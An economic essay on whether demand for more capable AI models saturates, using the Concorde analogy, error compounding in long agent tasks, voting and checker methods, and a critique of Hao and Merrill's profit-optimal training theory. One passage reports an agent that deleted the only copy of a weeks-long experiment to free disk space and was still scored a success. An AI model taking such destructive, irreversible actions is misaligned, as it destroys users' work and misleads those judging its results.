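Each doubling of an airliner's speed saves half as many hours as the doubling before it, because there is less flight time left to cut. Passengers also have to get to the airport, queue and collect their bags. If that takes four hours, Concorde shortens the whole journey from 9.5 hours to 6.5, or by less than a third, even though it flies more than twice as fast as a 707. The benefit of faster computing isn't limited in this way, because someone with a computer that is twice as fast can take on twice as much work instead of finishing the same work in half the time.

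Demand for faster airliners saturated, but the number of airline passengers grew about fifteenfold, from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. In a November 2024 column in the Taipei Times, Parmy Olson pointed out that airliners have also become safer, far more fuel efficient and cheaper to operate since the 1960s. AI could follow the same course if people bought far more of it every year but stopped paying extra for greater capability. Chipmakers might then do very well while developers of frontier models struggled.

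### From airliners to language models

In July 2026 Raffel applied Cegłowski's parable to language models, asking whether they might meet the same fate as the supersonic airliner. The argument is mostly about cost. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training costs for frontier models have been growing about fivefold a year, and leaked financial documents suggest that OpenAI's training costs have reached roughly $10 billion. At that rate, a $10 billion budget would grow to $250 billion in two years. Raffel asks at what point the improvement will no longer justify the expense.

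The essay also gives an example of capability that the user didn't need. The programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to fix a simple bug in a user interface. Fable built its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and suggests that researchers put more effort into shrinking models that are already good enough. As with Cegłowski's ten-second web page, a lot of computing went into a small result. Such use increases demand for computing, but it isn't evidence that users need stronger models.

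Raffel finds it hard to imagine groundbreaking benefits from greater capability in areas where models are already quite helpful. That may be right, but it leaves out the areas where they aren't helpful yet, and new uses have repeatedly surprised people who know computers well. In 2014, Cegłowski applied the airliner story to computing and said the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people didn't need it. He had a point about laptops and phones, but the later buyers of Nvidia's data-centre chips did want very high performance. Olson's column used the airliner plateau to argue that AI was levelling off and that businesses and regulators could expect a breathing space, but by the time Raffel wrote, models were settling conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

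Two premature forecasts don't refute a third. Raffel's question about cost stands even if every earlier user of the parable was too early.

### What can end a race for performance

Some kinds of improvement end when people can no longer perceive the difference. There is no point in shrinking the dots on a phone screen once they are too small to see. Something similar can happen with AI when a person judges the result by eye, as with a short email. But a computer program has to run and a drug has to work, whatever the user can perceive. Users may also fail to recognise a better answer that would have helped them, for example to a medical question, and so stop paying for capability while they could still benefit from it.

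Improving one part of a system sometimes helps little because the bottleneck is elsewhere. A faster plane doesn't shorten the queue at the airport, and Cegłowski noted that an enormous disk is no use to someone who has to fill it over a slow connection. Likewise, a laboratory that can run only two experiments a month may gain little from a model that proposes a hundred. But in Greenstein's account of mainframes, buyers kept upgrading whatever was holding them back and then wanted more computing power. A stronger AI model, unlike a faster plane, might also relieve the bottleneck itself, for instance by picking out the two experiments most likely to succeed.

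Rising cost is the closest parallel between Concorde and frontier AI, but AI has two advantages that Concorde lacked. The first is that a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach. Raffel cites another Epoch AI estimate, that the computation needed has halved about every eight months, a rate that would cut it to an eighth in two years. Flying at twice the speed of sound never became eight times cheaper. The next level of AI may be extremely expensive to reach, but it won't stay expensive for long if the trend continues. The second advantage is that AI can help researchers develop its successors, which a fast airliner can't do. If that help becomes large enough, the cost of further progress may rise much more slowly than Raffel fears.

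Supersonic planes harmed people other than their passengers, which gave governments a reason to restrict them. In 1964 the US Air Force flew supersonic planes over Oklahoma City for six months to see how residents would react to constant sonic booms, and many complained. Scientists also warned that the exhaust would damage the ozone layer. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which limited Concorde mostly to ocean routes. AI has harmful side effects too, and Raffel mentions the energy it uses. The essay also describes an AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, whose developers apparently built it around a mediocre model that runs locally. A speed limit was enough to prevent sonic booms because only very fast planes make them. Halting the development of stronger models would not stop a worm that runs on a mediocre one, although it might prevent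 more dangerous programs later.

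## Which tasks stop rewarding better performance, and which do not?

A company that sorts invoices and a company that trades shares may use the same AI model, but they gain different amounts from a better one. Once an invoice is in the right folder, no model can file it better. A trader has to spot a mispriced share before other traders do, so even a very good model may be worth replacing with a slightly better one.

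| Kind of task | Example | What a better model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold task | Sorting invoices | Nothing, once the answer is correct |
| Long task | Writing a large program over hundreds of steps | A greater chance that the whole job works |
| Costly-error task | Checking prescriptions | Fewer expensive mistakes |
| Contest | Trading, litigation, computer security | An advantage that lasts until the rival catches up |

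Many jobs fit more than one row. Sorting invoices is a threshold task, but looking for fraudulent ones is partly a contest, because fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working.

### Threshold tasks

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 invoices a month and its model files 9,950 of them correctly. A clerk paid $30 an hour spends two minutes finding and moving each of the other 50. Each mistake costs the firm $1, so a perfect model would save it $50 a month. The firm might switch to a cheaper or faster model, but it has almost no reason to pay for a more capable one.

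In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, the economist Garett Jones calls jobs "foolproof" when two mediocre workers provide as much effective labour as one excellent worker. An employer can then hire whichever is cheaper per unit of work. Much the same applies to the invoices, since two copies of a cheap model can each process half of them.

### Long tasks

Some jobs consist of many steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent of each other, the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *pⁿ*. The chance falls to one half when

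*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

| Success rate per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 13% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the job length that an AI has a 50% chance of completing ten times as long. For a buyer with a 100-step job, the work would go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

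The same buyer gains much less from the next improvement. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance of success by nine percentage points, leaving only one more to gain. A job of fixed length therefore saturates like any other. Greater reliability remains valuable only if someone has longer jobs worth doing.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long models could repeat an easy task without making a mistake. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing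 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed at about 50% or higher for 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on a single step.

A second test gave each model the whole list of words in one turn and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would have got about 99.99% of them right and Claude-4 Sonnet about 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length.

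Those models are now more than a year old, and a spreadsheet can add the numbers without mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call success at their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their results are good evidence that tests of short tasks can hide large differences between models, but they don't measure what those differences are worth to a buyer.

### How errors spread, and how agents recover

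The formula assumes that one mistake doesn't affect the next and that nobody repairs it. Both assumptions are often wrong.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier errors could lead to more errors later. When they replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, its accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. This happened even with models of more than 200 billion parameters. But "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, stayed about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

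The problem persists in more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science. In software, an agent got its next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of the difference is probably because an agent that has just made a mistake is more likely to be working on a hard task.

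Clustered errors make a flawless run more likely than evenly spread errors would. The software figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong overall. If those errors were spread evenly, a run of 28 steps, the average in the software data, would be flawless about 25% of the time (0.952^28). With a 3% risk of error after each correct step, it is flawless about 43% of the time (0.97^28). Putting a model's average accuracy into *pⁿ* can therefore make long tasks look harder than they are.

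Whether an agent recovers from its first mistake depends a lot on the feedback its environment provides. Software agents still solved the task in 72% of runs with a mistake, although their own reasoning missed the mistake 76% of the time. A failing test or an error message usually revealed it. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong, but they solved the task in only 19% of those runs because they had no comparable way to check a repair. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to survive in a simulated world, similarly found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled when no error message prompted them to act.

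A model that only rereads its own work is less dependable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model corrected 16.7%. The more accurate model's errors may have been harder to correct.

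Agents also overlook evidence they already have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves. The results do suggest that a stronger model or a separate checker could prevent many failures without any new information.

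Researchers have also tried to infer how the risk of failure changes during a task. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute of that time. If so, tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had estimated a lower ratio, between a sixth and a quarter.

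*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) dropped the constant-risk model. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, and for every AI model it implied that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk stays constant within each task. Suppose each step succeeds 99.9% of the time in half of all tasks and 95% of the time in the other half. Overall success is then 67% for tasks of 20 steps and 54% for tasks of 40, so a third of runs appear to fail in the first 20 steps and only a fifth of the rest in the next 20.

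Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations, so the paper used repeated runs of the same task. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, an agent will tend to succeed every time at some and fail every time at others. Zhao found no clear sign of declining risk for any model. The repeated runs in METR's older data suggested that risk rises for five frontier models (those with a 50% time horizon of at least 100 minutes). That result rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and it may only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs.

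All these curves may mislead buyers who need high reliability. Ord points out that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, yet one gives a twentieth of the other's estimate for the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability, for example three minutes instead of an hour.

### Costly errors

A stronger model is worth its price when

(*e*₁ − *e*₂) × *L* > *c*,

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error rates of the weaker and stronger models, *L* is the cost of an error and *c* is the extra price per task. If the stronger model cuts errors from 2% to 1% and costs $0.50 more, it pays when an error costs more than $50. It would be a waste of money for the invoices, where an error costs $1, but a bargain for prescriptions if a mistake can put someone in hospital.

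Reducing errors still brings smaller and smaller benefits, much as making airliners faster did. If an error costs $1,000, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% saves $10 per task, the next halving saves $5, and the one after that saves $2.50. At an error rate of 0.25%, even a perfect model would save only another $2.50 per task.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) turns this reasoning into a method for choosing between models. The method adds up the price of an answer, the cost of waiting for it and the "price of error", the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake. The best model has the lowest expected total. Zellinger and Thomson applied the method to six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The three reasoning (or "thinking") models made far fewer errors than the others but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question.

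Reasoning models were the better buy even when a mistake cost very little. Zellinger and Thomson give the break-even cost of a mistake as $0.01 in one place and $0.20 in another, both less than most people would pay to avoid redoing five minutes of work. When waiting cost $5 a minute, the break-even cost rose to about $10. They conclude that companies automating meaningful human work should usually choose the most powerful model available.

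That advice is too broad. It comes from tests on difficult mathematics, where the weaker models made many mistakes. On easy questions, weaker and stronger models may both be right nearly every time, so buyers have little reason to pay more for the stronger one, even when errors are expensive. The models all date from April 2025 or earlier, so the dollar figures are probably out of date, though the method isn't.

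Estimating the price of error can be harder than estimating the error rate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start with a malpractice payout of about $500,000. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong and one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two thirds of lawsuits follow a real error. The expected payout per wrong diagnosis is then

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333,

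though they also round the price of error up to about $1,000. Both figures leave out the harm to patients who never sue. A hospital that counted only its legal costs might refuse a model that its patients would gladly have paid for.

Agents can also do more damage than the task was worth. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, destroying weeks of computation. It then finished the job, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, three quarters of them irreversible. A customer who looks only at whether agents finish their tasks will underestimate the harm their errors cause.

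### Contests

In a contest, the value of a model depends on what the other side has. Suppose two companies are fighting over $1 million in court and each has an even chance of winning. If one buys its lawyers a better model that raises its chance to 55%, its expected winnings rise by $50,000 and the other side's fall by the same amount. If the other side then buys the same model, the odds return to 50–50. Both companies have paid for the model and neither is better off, but either would lose $50,000 in expected winnings if it alone gave the model up.

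Willingness to pay for more capability can therefore exceed the benefit to users as a whole. Each of the two companies has good reason to pay, though together they gain nothing. This can happen again with every new model, so no fixed level of capability stays good enough for long.

The value of the prize still limits how much it makes sense to spend on winning. A better model also can't help much in a lawsuit where the law and the facts clearly favour one side. Some contests also benefit people outside them. Traders who correct a wrong price sooner may make the market slightly more useful to others, though the profit from being a millisecond faster can be much larger than that benefit.

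In computer security, a stronger model would stop being useful for a particular program once the defender had fixed every flaw that an attacker could use. But programmers keep adding new flaws as they change their software, and the defender can't be sure that a stronger model wouldn't find an old one. A bank may therefore want a better model even after its current one has stopped finding problems.

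### O-rings and superstars

Economists studied rising returns to quality long before language models. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a model after the part that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components. In this model a product requires *n* tasks, and the expected output is

*kᵅ* × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*) × *nB*.

Each *q* is the average share of the product's value that remains after one worker does their task. A worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product 5% of the time has a *q* of 0.95. *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone works perfectly, *k* is capital, and *α* determines how strongly output responds to capital.

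If every *q* is the same, the bracket is *pⁿ* again. But Kremer's model also shows that improving one task is worth more when the other tasks are done well. Take a product worth $1 million that needs ten tasks, and suppose a better AI model raises the *q* of one task from 0.90 to 0.99. If the other nine tasks are at 0.99, the improvement is worth about $82,000. If they are at 0.80, it is worth about $12,000, because a mistake in another task will probably ruin the product anyway. Kremer concluded that firms with good workers would bid the most for other good workers. By the same logic, the best-run firms may be the most eager buyers of frontier models.

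Kremer also considered production in stages, where workers can discard a faulty item before anyone spends more time on it. The most skilled workers then belong at the end, where a mistake destroys the most earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and if their work was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A company could use a cheap model for first drafts and an expensive one to finish them, but this only works if someone inspects the drafts. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error typically entered about 18% of the way through and stayed hidden for most of the run. For such jobs, it may make more sense to use the strongest model to make the plan.

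Sherwin Rosen's 1981 superstar model explains how small differences in quality can produce large differences in sellers' earnings. If people would rather hear one excellent singer than several mediocre ones, and a recording lets that singer reach everyone at little extra cost, a slightly better singer can take most of the market. Frontier AI models partly fit this description. A developer can offer the same trained model to millions of customers at once, but every answer uses computing power, and an agent that works for hours can use a lot of it. Customers can also find substitutes, such as several attempts by a cheaper model. Perri (2012) argues in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* that Rosen's main result may not hold in every market with superstars, so a developer with a slightly better model can't count on earning far more than its rivals.

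### When cheaper models can do the same work

Kremer assumed that a firm can't replace one good worker with several worse ones. With AI it sometimes can, by running a cheap model many times and comparing the results.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Their 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other. They also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

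If a model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance that the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps. This raises the even-odds length from 69 steps to roughly 670,000 without a stronger model, and the company pays for only a little over three answers per step. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that gpt-4.1-mini would cost less for this job than higher-priced reasoning models, even if those models never made a mistake.

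The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The model was given a winning strategy, so it didn't have to work one out, and each move was small enough that the model nearly always got it right. Its errors were also mostly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sample steps, it got no step wrong both times. But a model that misunderstands a contract may make the same mistake every time, and then the wrong answer will win the vote.

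Voting also works badly if it comes after too many steps. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps between votes, because few attempts get every step right. This may explain why Sinha and colleagues found that voting on the final answer to a long sum helped only a little.

A separate checker can help when the work doesn't divide into such small steps. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes in agents' work, and it did this better than much larger frontier models. The best of those found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, choosing the run that Scout rated highest raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%.

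The data had five runs per task, so the customer would pay for four extra runs to gain 8.4 percentage points. By the rule for costly errors, and ignoring the cost of Scout itself, that is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about 48 times the price of a run (4/0.084). A stronger model that reached 90.2% for less than the price of those five runs would be a better deal. On SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, three runs per task raised success only from 75.6% to 78.0%, so a failure would have to cost more than 83 times the price of a run to justify the two extra runs.

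If a check reliably recognises a correct answer, the customer can keep trying until one passes. The average cost per correct answer is then

(price of an attempt + cost of a check) / success rate.

Suppose a weak model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a strong one costs $1 and succeeds 95% of the time. If an automatic check costs $0.05, a correct answer costs $0.30 from the weak model and about $1.11 from the strong one. If a person checks each answer for $5, a correct answer costs $10.20 from the weak model and about $6.32 from the strong one. The weak model is cheaper only when a check costs less than $0.90.

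This formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. Zellinger and Thomson object that a model which answers half of all questions correctly won't necessarily get a particular question right if it keeps trying. It may solve the same half every time and never solve the rest, however many cheap attempts it makes.

Another way to save money is a cascade, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a larger one if its confidence is low. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, the large model alone usually did better than a cascade when speed mattered little and each error cost more than $0.10. But a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B beat the large model alone in most scenarios, even with errors costing up to $10,000. That model was one of the weaker ones on its own, but it was unusually good at detecting its own likely errors.

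## How strongly must demand respond to quality for ever larger training runs to pay?

A larger training run pays only if the better model brings in enough new business to cover the run's cost. Altman's case for growing investment relied on the value of intelligence rising extremely fast, but he gave no figures for that rise. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (large language models), Hao and Merrill (2026) took the growth in training as given and worked out how strongly demand would have to respond to quality for a profit-seeking company to choose that growth.

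### Who buys a better model

In Hao and Merrill's theory, each buyer has a single quality threshold. Quality, *q*, depends on how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. The number of buyers with a threshold near *q* is proportional to

1 / *q*^(1+*γ*),

and the highest price that a developer can charge for a token is proportional to the number of buyers whose threshold the model meets. Adding up the buyers from *q* = 1, where nobody pays yet, gives

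*f*(*q*) = (1 − *q*^(−*γ*)) / *γ*, or ln *q* when *γ* = 0.

The exponent *γ* (gamma) describes how quickly new buyers run out as quality rises. Above zero, each doubling of quality adds less than the one before, and the total can never exceed 1/*γ*, so the market eventually saturates. At zero, every doubling adds the same amount, and the total has no ceiling. Below zero, each doubling adds more than the last. At −1, *f* rises linearly with quality.

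| | *q* = 2 | *q* = 4 | *q* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* when *γ* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| *f* when *γ* = 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| *f* when *γ* = −0.77 | 0.92 | 2.48 | 5.14 |
| *f* when *γ* = −1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Training compute, compared with *q* = 1 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1 million times |

The last row comes from a simplified scaling law,

*q* = min(*an*^*α*, *bd*^*α*),

where *n* is the number of parameters, *d* is the number of tokens of training text, and *a* and *b* measure how efficiently the training method uses each. Because quality equals the smaller of the two terms, adding parameters without adding text achieves nothing. Hao and Merrill set *α* at about 0.3. Doubling quality then takes about ten times as many parameters (2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10) and ten times as much text, which means about 100 times as much computation.

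### Revenue against cost

If the developer sells *t* tokens, the price of each is *ωf*(*q*) − *δt*. Here *ω* scales what buyers will pay, and *δ* is how much the price has to fall to sell one more token. Training takes about 6*nd* arithmetic operations and each token sold takes about 2*n*. If a dollar buys *E* operations, profit is

*t*(*ωf*(*q*) − *δt*) − (6*nd* + 2*nt*) / *E*.

Choosing the most profitable number of tokens leaves the developer with

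(*ωf*(*q*) − 2*n*/*E*)² / 4*δ*

before it pays for training. The square is there because a better model lets the developer charge more for each token and also sell more tokens. If *f* doubles and serving costs are small, earnings quadruple.

Suppose a model with *q* = 2 costs $1 billion to train and earns $5 billion before training costs. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of serving the model. A model with *q* = 4 would cost $100 billion to train. It would earn about $11 billion if *γ* is 1, $20 billion if it is 0, $37 billion if it is −0.77 and $45 billion if it is −1, so the developer would lose at least about $55 billion in every case.

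If better chips and training methods cut both training costs by 90%, the stronger model costs $10 billion to train. At *γ* = 0 it makes a profit of $10 billion, about twice the weaker model's. At *γ* = 1 it makes little more than $1 billion, so the developer should stay with the weaker model.

In this theory, the most profitable level of spending keeps growing only because chips and training methods keep improving. If both stopped improving, there would be one most profitable model size, even at *γ* = −1.

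### The published estimate

For the speed of those improvements, Hao and Merrill used figures that Epoch AI publishes on its dashboard. Training compute was growing fivefold a year and the number of operations per dollar 1.37-fold. Algorithmic efficiency was growing threefold, meaning that a given level of performance needed a third as much computation each year. From their theory they derived an upper limit on the yearly growth of profit-optimal training spending:

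1.37^((1−*αγ*)/(1+*αγ*)) × 3^(−*γ*/(1+*αγ*)).

At *γ* = −1 the limit is 8.6 (the paper prints 7.59), well above five. The limit falls as *γ* rises and reaches five at about −0.77, so the observed growth could be profit-optimal only at that value or lower. For *γ* = 0, which the paper treats as a reasonable but very uncertain default, a separate derivation gives a limit of 3 × 1.37 = 4.11. The paper concludes that training compute has been growing too fast for most values of *γ*, but not all.

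At −0.77, each doubling of quality has to add about 1.7 times as much to *f* as the doubling before it. Nobody has observed customers behaving this way. Hao and Merrill inferred −0.77 from the growth of training compute, and would have got the same number whether developers had correctly foreseen strong demand or were wasting their investors' money.

### Correcting the estimate

The limits are loose. As *γ* approaches zero, the general formula falls to 1.37, but the separate result for exactly zero allows 4.11. Demand at *γ* = −0.001 is almost identical to demand at zero, so the most profitable growth rate can't really triple between them.

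The estimate also depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts at about sixfold a year instead of threefold. The paper uses scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 AI models on a single capability scale. It then compares models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training method, so the differences between them show how much capability comes from extra compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among frontier models, capability rose by 0.297 a year more than extra compute explained, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

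With six instead of three, Hao and Merrill's formula gives a break-even *γ* of about −0.55. But each Llama family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues' estimates from them range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year.

The formula also describes spending in dollars, while the fivefold figure counts operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Using 3.5 instead of 5 moves the published break-even from −0.77 to −0.60.

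A more serious problem is that Hao and Merrill represent algorithmic progress by letting the product *ab* triple every year. Under their own scaling law, the computation needed for a given quality is proportional to 1/(*ab*)^(1/*α*), so tripling *ab* would cut it by a factor of 39, not three. With this corrected, the formula allows growth of only about 2.9-fold a year even at *γ* = −1, less than the observed 3.5-fold.

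Leaving out serving costs, which matter less and less in this theory as hardware improves, gives a simpler and more exact answer. Call the number of training operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *effective compute*. When *γ* is negative and quality is well above 1, revenue is proportional to

(effective compute)^*ε*, where *ε* = −*αγ*.

Profit is highest when a share *ε* of revenue goes to training. If a dollar buys *G* times as much effective compute each year as the year before, training spending should grow by a factor of *G*^(*ε*/(1−*ε*)) a year. With *G* = 3 × 1.37 = 4.11, spending grows 3.5-fold a year only if *ε* ≈ 0.47, and therefore *γ* ≈ −1.6.

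| Calculation | Break-even *γ* | Revenue gain needed from ten times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and Merrill's formula and inputs | −0.77 | 1.7 times |
| Their formula, sixfold algorithmic gain | −0.55 | 1.5 times |
| Their formula, 3.5-fold growth in spending | −0.60 | 1.5 times |
| Simplified solution, threefold algorithmic gain | −1.6 | 3.0 times |
| Simplified solution, sixfold algorithmic gain | −1.2 | 2.4 times |

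So the published figure probably understates how strongly demand must respond to quality. The last two rows both require *γ* to be below −1, which Hao and Merrill thought an unconventional assumption because what buyers would pay would then rise faster than quality.

The last column is a better guide than *γ*, which depends on the scale for quality. Estimates of *α* in the studies Hao and Merrill cite run from 0.18 to 0.35, and a different *α* would change *γ* a lot without changing the revenue a developer needs. Tripling revenue with ten times the effective compute doesn't sound impossible for a young industry. It may also be easier near the start, because *f* begins at zero and the first doublings of quality multiply *f* by more than later ones do. It becomes harder when a company has to triple its revenue repeatedly.

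At *γ* = 0, the best training budget is proportional to ln *q*, and it grows by roughly the same number of dollars each year, not by the same multiple. Logarithmic demand, Hao and Merrill's default, therefore can't support exponential growth in spending, although their limit of 4.11 seems to allow it.

### Rivals, data and AI research

Hao and Merrill assume that the developer has a monopoly, so customers can only buy its model or go without. If a rival already sells a model with *q* = 2, a developer that reaches *q* = 4 can charge mainly for the difference. At *γ* = 0 that is 1.39 − 0.69 = 0.70, half of what a monopolist could charge for, and the advantage lasts only until the rival catches up. *Power Couple* (2026) examines two developers that choose their capabilities and then their prices, and likewise finds that competition can reduce the private return to added capability.

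Competition can also make developers hurry. If the rival reaches *q* = 4 first, a developer that stays at *q* = 2 may lose existing customers, which gives it a reason to train a stronger model. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. A rival can therefore reduce the revenue from a stronger model while increasing the losses from not having one.

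Running out of training text would change the result more drastically. If only *D* tokens are available, there is no point in adding more parameters than that text can support, so the best training budget is proportional to *D*²/*E*. If the amount of text is fixed and chips do 37% more work per dollar each year, the best budget falls by 27% a year, because the same training run keeps getting cheaper. For the budget to grow 3.5-fold a year instead, the supply of useful text would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year (√(3.5 × 1.37) ≈ 2.2).

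Hao and Merrill treat text as free and don't say how much is left. Using existing models to generate more training data would loosen the limit on data, but it takes computing power, so data would add to the cost of training.

The theory also leaves out an effect that favours larger training runs. It assumes that chips and algorithms improve at the same rate whatever the developer does, but a stronger model may help researchers find better training methods, making its successor cheaper to train. A model that costs $10 billion to train and earns $6 billion from customers is still worth training if it saves the company $5 billion on the next one. Hao and Merrill acknowledge that they left this out. If AI already does much of a developer's research, demand doesn't have to respond to quality as strongly as the table suggests for larger runs to pay.

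*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, includes a feedback loop. More computing power lets AI take over more tasks, which raises the economy's output, and part of that output pays for more computing power and research. But GATE calculates which investments would be best for consumers over time, as if a benevolent planner made all the decisions. A company that made one of these investments might not earn its money back.

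### Charging more for higher quality

A real developer can sell its tokens at different prices. Mussa and Rosen worked out in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978) how a monopolist should price a range of products when it knows that some buyers care more about quality but can't tell which ones. Suppose a developer has two hobbyists for every professional. A professional would pay $200 a month for the strong model and $50 for the weak one, and a hobbyist would pay $20 for the weak one. If the developer charges $20 for the weak model, a professional who buys it gets $30 more in value than they pay. The developer therefore can't charge more than $170 for the strong model without losing professionals to the weak one. At that price, each group of three brings in $210.

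The developer can earn more by making the weak model worse. If the worse version is worth $30 to a professional and $15 to a hobbyist, the developer can charge $15 for it and $185 for the strong one, for a total of $215. Mussa and Rosen found that a monopolist almost always gives its less demanding customers lower quality than they would get under competition, and sometimes prices them out of the market.

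*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) extended this reasoning to buyers who use AI for many tasks and value accuracy differently in each. Under certain assumptions, a single number can summarise how much a buyer wants, which makes the seller's problem much like Mussa and Rosen's. The seller can implement the best menu by charging a fixed fee and a price per token, with higher markups for heavier users. In the revised version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, customers commit to a budget and can spend it on any kind of token. The revision also covers competition from open-source models, which changes both who buys and how much computing they buy.

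By selling a menu of models at different prices, a developer can earn more from the few buyers who value the frontier most, even if everybody else is content with the weaker model. It might then need less overall growth in demand to make larger training runs pay than it would with Hao and Merrill's single price. But neither Mussa and Rosen nor Bergemann and colleagues tried to work out how much a company should spend on training a better model.

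Published prices give some idea of how much more buyers have to pay for quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matches the list prices of models sold by the token with a capability scale based on benchmark scores. In the earliest 13-month period, from February 2024, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much (e^1.24). In the last, ending in July 2026, it cost about 1.9 times as much (e^0.63). A more cautious treatment of measurement error gives smaller premiums, which also fell.

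A smaller premium doesn't measure *γ*, because it could mean that buyers care less about quality, that competition is stronger, or that capable models have become cheaper to run. List prices also leave out discounts.

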